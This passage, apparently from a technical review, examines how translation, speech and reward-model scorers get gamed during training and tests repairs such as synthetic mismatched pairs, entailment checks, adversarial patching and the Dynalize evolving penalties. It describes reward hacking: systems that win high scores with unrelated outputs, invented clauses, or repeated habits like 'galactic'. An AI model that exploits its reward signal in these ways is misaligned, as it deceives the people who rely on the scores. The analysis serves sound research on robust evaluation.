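The two groups of scorers disagreed widely on English to Egyptian Arabic. The system Yolu had a CometKiwi score of 0.658, against 0.552 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also led on MetricX and xCOMET. Both language-model judges strongly preferred Gemini, which GPT-4.1 scored at 84.5 against 63.9 for Yolu. Yolu still ranked slightly ahead overall, with 5.4 to Gemini's 5.6 (lower is better). This fits the warning, but we can't tell from the scores whether Yolu chose its outputs with QE or which group of scorers was right.

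Human ratings replace the automatic ranking where they exist. The preliminary ranking contains no human ratings, so it can't show how large the bias was. The automatic scores also help determine which systems people rate. For each language pair with human evaluation, the organisers picked the eight highest-ranked systems that met limits on size and training data, then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18. For any system left out, the automatic ranking is final. An undeserved high score can therefore push a better system out of the human evaluation, where people might have corrected the mistake.

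System rankings are also a poor way to detect unrelated outputs. In the earlier stress test, random sentences scored about 0.4 lower than real translations on CometKiwi. If one output in a hundred were unrelated, a system's average would fall by only about 0.004, even though the scorer had penalised every unrelated output. Lavie and colleagues found that large language models were strong at ranking systems in 2025, but that older reference-based scorers were better at scoring individual segments, which is the task involved in catching an unrelated sentence.

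### Counting what passed the filter

A developer can't tell how many unrelated pairs a filter lets through just by watching it work. From a million pairs, 200,000 of them mismatched, the invented filter keeps 720,000 good pairs and 60,000 mismatched ones. A filter that kept 97.5 per cent of the good pairs and no mismatched ones would also keep 780,000, so the number of pairs kept doesn't distinguish the two filters. Reading the 220,000 rejected pairs doesn't help much either. Of these, 64 per cent are mismatched, which makes the filter look effective, but the rejected pairs don't include the 60,000 mismatched ones it kept.

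Better translations after filtering, like those Peter and colleagues obtained, are evidence that the kept pairs were better on average, but they don't show how many mismatches remain. Any dataset of hallucinations collected automatically by a detector has the same problem, because it leaves out the cases the detector misses.

People have to read a random sample of what the filter kept. If 7.7 per cent of the pairs were mismatched, a sample of 500 would contain about 38 mismatches, too many to miss. But if only one pair in 10,000 were unrelated, the same sample would contain none about 95 per cent of the time. Finding none in 500 pairs shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, so a set of 780,000 pairs could still contain more than 4,000 unrelated ones.

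## Trials of repairs

Developers have tried to stop high scores for unrelated outputs by retraining the scorer on such outputs, changing the rule that combines the scorer's parts, or correcting the score while a system trains on it. Most of these repairs help with the fault they target. Testing a repair on faults it wasn't built for is more informative, because a system that trains on the score may exploit one of those instead.

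### Adding unrelated sentences to the training data

In the toy case, a few unrelated sentences in the training data were enough to penalize the scorer for ignoring the source. In practice it is easy to add too many, as Siani, Kernerman and Kernerman (2026) found with an English–Hebrew scorer in *Semi-Synthetic Parallel Data for Translation Quality Estimation*.

One trial started with about 14,000 translations that a linguist had scored from 1 to 5. Professional translations and artificial errors expanded the set to about 200,000, with a point taken off for each wrong gender or number. A BERT model trained on this data reached a correlation of 0.85 on its test set. But its scores for English sentences paired with random Hebrew ones varied instead of staying at 1. A reader of Hebrew can spot many agreement errors without the English, so the model may have reached 0.85 with little use of the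 source.

Siani and colleagues then added 200,000 mismatched pairs with a score of 0. The retrained model gave 0 even to good translations, and its correlation barely reached 0.2. We would expect this from a model that still couldn't recognise a mismatch, since half of the labels were now 0 and the rest were spread over five values, making 0 the safest guess for any pair. The researchers cut the share of mismatched pairs to a third. Later models, trained on larger mixtures, reached correlations of 0.88 and 0.92.

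These correlations don't show that the repair worked, because Siani and colleagues give no separate result for unrelated sentences. Unrelated pairs in a test set can also raise the correlation by themselves. Suppose a well-calibrated scorer has a correlation of 0.65 with ratings of real translations, which have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Now let a sixth of the test set be unrelated pairs labelled 0, and let the scorer recognise all of them. The correlation becomes

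$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac56\times0.65^2+\tfrac{5}{36}\times4^2}{\tfrac56\times1^2+\tfrac{5}{36}\times4^2}}\approx0.92,$$

although the scorer ranks real translations no better than before.

Juraska and colleagues used a much smaller proportion of artificial examples in MetricX-24. They made these examples from past WMT data to cover faults that are rare in the rated translations, such as unrelated sentences, missing or added content, and missing final punctuation. They included the examples in both stages of training, the first of which used 0-to-100 ratings and the second a mixture of those ratings and scores from marked errors.

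MetricX-24 did better than its predecessor on a test set of such faults and agreed better with human ratings. So the artificial examples can't have reduced that agreement much, though other improvements in the new version could have offset a small drop.

The test set contains the same kinds of fault as the training data, so it can't show how the scorer handles other kinds. Other teams' results are mixed. In the swap test by Gain and colleagues, MetricX-24's scores changed a lot when the source was wrong. But when Liu and colleagues used its QE version as a reward, it gave a good score to a translation with an invented clause. Added content was one of the faults in MetricX-24's training data, so the artificial examples didn't fully cover even the faults they were meant for.

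### What MetricX-25 kept

According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, MetricX-25 still uses the artificial examples in both training stages but is built on a newer language model, Gemma 3. Two other changes may affect how it scores unrelated outputs and text in the wrong language.

One change is that every example in the second training stage now includes the source. At that stage, MetricX-24 was also trained on examples with only a reference. The developers dropped those examples partly because the professionals who marked errors had worked from the source and had no reference.

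The other change is that the input now names the source and target languages. The developers did this to avoid penalising text that should stay untranslated, such as a passage already correct in the target dialect. The label also gives a QE scorer the language the user wanted. MetricX-24 lacked this information when it gave a Korean translation a good score when the task was to translate into Chinese.

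The paper compares the versions by agreement with human ratings and doesn't test either effect separately. Without a reference, MetricX-25 ordered 54.8 per cent of English–German translation pairs as people did, compared with 52.6 per cent for MetricX-24. For Japanese–Chinese, the figure rose from 53.0 to 56.7 per cent. Results for ranking whole systems were mixed.

A third change could weaken the artificial examples for long texts. MetricX-25 no longer limits error scores to 25, because the errors in a long document can add up to more. But artificial examples still get labels of at most 25, so a long translation with eight major errors, at 5 points each, would get a worse label than an unrelated text. The developers acknowledge the mismatch, but they consider 25 reasonable for single sentences, which make up most of their artificial examples.

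*HydraQE* (2026) also describes a scorer, for speech translation, whose training data include unrelated sentences made in the same way. Its developers wanted more examples at the low end of the scale because their rated data lean towards high scores. They made few examples of small errors, since changing one word may ruin the meaning or hardly affect it, which makes such examples hard to label automatically. The method is therefore much better suited to unrelated sentences than to small errors such as a wrong hour in a timetable.

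Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) still uses MetricX-24, together with COMET, to compare new translation models with the general-purpose models they came from.

### Adding a test of entailment

Adding a separate check to an existing scorer avoids having to retrain it. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, argued that many scorers miss errors because they measure similarity of meaning. "The train leaves at nine" is very similar to "The train leaves at eight" but doesn't follow from it. They therefore turned to natural language inference models. For translation, they averaged the probabilities that each text implies the other to get an entailment score $N$, then combined it with an ordinary score $M$:

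$$C=w\,N+(1-w)\,M,$$

after rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1.

Chen and Eger's test has twelve kinds of fault, nine in meaning and three in fluency. It is harder than DEMETR because the scorer must choose between a correct paraphrase of the reference and a near-copy with an error, such as a changed number. The table gives accuracy on the faults in meaning and correlation with human ratings of individual translations. Chen and Eger tried two entailment models, and the table shows the one that did better on the faults in meaning.

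| Scorer | Accuracy, with reference | Correlation, with reference | Accuracy, without reference | Correlation, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 67.0% | 0.676 | 74.5% | 0.620 |
| BLEURT | 79.8% | 0.708 | | |
| Entailment alone | 92.3% | 0.439 | 85.8% | 0.149 |

Entailment models are much better at detecting these errors but are poor measures of overall quality, especially without a reference. They were also mostly no better than chance at detecting faults in fluency.

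The combination worked better than either part for most scorers. With $w$ between 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy on the deliberate faults rose by 14 to 16 per cent on average and agreement with human ratings by 5 to 6 per cent. Agreement improved less for the trained scorers. With $w$ at 0.2, COMET's rose by only 1.5 per cent and BLEURT's fell slightly, although both became more robust. The repair helped least with QE scorers, which use no references, and raised their robustness by only about 6 to 7 per cent.

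Chen and Eger didn't train the entailment models on their twelve faults, so this test is fairer than one whose training data contain the same faults. But they used their test sets to choose how to turn the models' probabilities into a score. When they made that choice without using the dataset being tested, accuracy on the faults fell by only 0.7 per cent.

The twelve faults did not include unrelated outputs, but entailment would probably work well on those too, because it was among the best detectors of fully detached translations in Dale and colleagues' comparison.

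Even a perfect entailment score needs enough weight to rank an unrelated sentence below ordinary corrections. "The weather is mild." has a SOME score of 1.013, and the best ordinary system has 0.846. If the entailment score is 0 for the weather sentence and 1 for the ordinary corrections, and the rescaling is ignored, the weather sentence still scores higher at an entailment weight of 0.1 (0.91 to 0.86). At a weight of 0.2, it scores lower (0.81 to 0.88).

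### Multiplying instead of adding

A product makes it harder for good English to compensate for a lost meaning. SOME could, for example, multiply its meaning score by the average of its other two scores:

$$P(s,h)=M(s,h)\,\frac{G(h)+F(h)}{2}.$$

For "The weather is mild." as a correction of the question about a job, this gives

$$0.431\times\frac{1.031+1.012}{2}\approx0.44.$$

If an ordinary correction has a meaning score of 1 and averages 0.84 for grammaticality and fluency, the product of the two is 0.84. The same three models, without retraining, now score it well above the unrelated output.

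This result is calculated, not tested in a trial, and it depends on the meaning model. The weather sentence would win again if its meaning score rose above about 0.83, or 3.5 on the raters' scale from 1 to 4. A fixed sentence is unlikely to score that high for every source, but a search that picks a different sentence for each source might do better, as the one against IMPARA did.

The product also makes ordinary systems' scores more sensitive to small errors in the meaning score. If the meaning model scored one system's corrections 0.02 too low on average, the system's score would fall by about 0.017, which is the whole gap between the best and worst of the ten ordinary systems on SOME. Since the meaning score barely agreed with human rankings of ordinary corrections, the new formula might rank those systems less accurately than the old one.

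A hard cut-off like IMPARA's makes errors of its own, and averaging ranks across scorers helps only if they fail on different outputs.

### Patching a speech scorer

Developers can search for faults that a scorer misses and retrain it on what they find, instead of guessing the faults in advance. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, October 2026) tested this on a model that predicts how listeners would rate a recording. Developers use such predictors as rewards when they train speech enhancers, which remove noise from recordings.

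Alavi and Williamson trained an attacker to raise the predicted rating by making small changes to a compressed form of the speech. If the rating rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse, they counted the result as a successful attack. They then retrained the predictor to score the unaltered version $\hat{x}$ above the altered version $y$ by a margin of 0.5, adding the penalty

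$$\max\{0,\;0.5-(R(\hat{x})-R(y))\}$$

to its usual training loss, where $R$ is the predicted rating. They repeated the cycle three times. For comparison, they trained another predictor on random changes of the same size, without an attacker or any check for success.

Each predictor then served as the reward for training a small speech enhancer. The table shows how the enhancer's results changed. PESQ, ESTOI and SI-SDR compare the enhanced recording with a clean one. PESQ estimates perceived quality, ESTOI estimates intelligibility, and SI-SDR measures signal distortion. Higher scores are better for all three.

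| Measure | Original predictor | Patched predictor | Predictor trained on random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.263 | +0.269 | +0.334 |
| PESQ | −0.226 | −0.034 | +0.019 |
| ESTOI | −0.057 | −0.038 | −0.043 |
| SI-SDR (decibels) | −6.1 | −5.8 | −5.7 |

With the original predictor, the reward rose while all three outside measures (PESQ, ESTOI and SI-SDR) fell. With the patched predictor, the reward rose as much and PESQ hardly changed, but ESTOI and SI-SDR still fell. The difference in PESQ is uncertain because it comes from only three training runs per predictor, with standard deviations of 0.170 and 0.126. Alavi and Williamson did not run a listening test.

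The predictor trained on random changes did at least as well on PESQ as the one trained on successful attacks. Searching for attacks therefore had no clear advantage over disturbing the speech at random. A developer who tested only the predictor trained on attacks would probably have credited the search with the improvement.

The patches also failed on attacks they weren't built for. When Alavi and Williamson attacked through a different compression system, the success rate was 6.5 per cent against the original predictor and 13 to 16 per cent against the patched ones. Attacks that used the predictor's gradients worked on nearly every recording, with or without a patch. Training on random changes didn't solve either problem.

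Training on examples from all three kinds of attack was more effective, cutting the success rate of attacks through the second compression system to 1.6 per cent and of gradient attacks to 84 per cent. But on twelve outside datasets, the average correlation with human rankings of systems fell from 0.731 to 0.552. The ordinary patch lowered it only to 0.637, and training on random changes only to 0.696. Alavi and Williamson suggest that a predictor trained to give altered speech low scores also underrates speech that is merely noisy.

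The patched predictor detected the original predictor's failure. It gave 2.77 to the enhancer trained on the original predictor, compared with 3.72 for the enhancer before that training. As Alavi and Williamson allow, this drop may mean only that the patched predictor gives degraded audio lower scores. But it gave 3.99 to the enhancer trained on the patched predictor itself, even though that enhancer's ESTOI and SI-SDR had fallen.

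One failed attack is also weak evidence that a patch works. When the researchers retrained the attacker from different random starting points, its success against one patched predictor ranged from 0 to 38 per cent. They recommend training several attackers and reporting the result of the most successful. All these attacks altered a recording slightly, so the study doesn't test whether a patch would help with unrelated content.

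### Penalties that change during training

Liu and colleagues added their language and word checks by hand after seeing how a translation system exploited MetricX-24. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automate that process during training. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts points for unwanted behaviors as they appear.

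Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores. It looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one penalty to a list if it finds evidence under at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every output against the list. The reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$ is

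$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the output shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. A penalty leaves the list once the sampled outputs no longer trigger it.

The reward model treats a score difference of $d$ as a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ that people prefer the higher-scoring output. If two outputs start with equal scores, one penalty lowers the predicted chance that people prefer the penalised output from 50 to 38 per cent, and five penalties lower it to about 8 per cent.

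Baldo and colleagues tried the method on replies to counselling patients and on short stories. They estimated real quality with an outside benchmark for each task. The reward-model scores in the table are averages from late in training, before any penalties.

| Task and training | Reward-model score | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
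| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties improved benchmark results on both tasks, even though reward-model scores were lower. They slowed the decline in benchmark results but didn't quite stop it, since the final results were still below the best ones.

Without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. This is a milder form of the constant output. A scorer that rates one output at a time can't detect such repetition, but it is obvious to anyone who reads answers to several prompts together. Dynalize would therefore probably catch a system that answered everything with "The weather is mild." If the system gave a different unrelated answer each time, the language model would have to detect that the answers were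 off topic. Baldo and colleagues didn't test whether it can.

The method also can't prevent a habit from appearing. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way until a penalty for that opening was added. Checking every output also adds to the computation needed for training. Baldo and colleagues trained on only one task at a time.

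They then tried to fix the reward model itself, using the habits they had found in the counselling task. They made about 15,000 new training pairs, each with a good reply that triggered no penalty and another that triggered at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained model's accuracy on its usual test was 78.61 per cent, almost the same as the 78.48 per cent before.

A new training run exploited the retrained model too. The scores the model gave kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, and most of the habits that emerged were new. As with the speech predictor, retraining on known failures left others to exploit, and the usual accuracy test did not detect them. Adding changing penalties to the retrained model again led to better benchmark results than using the model alone.
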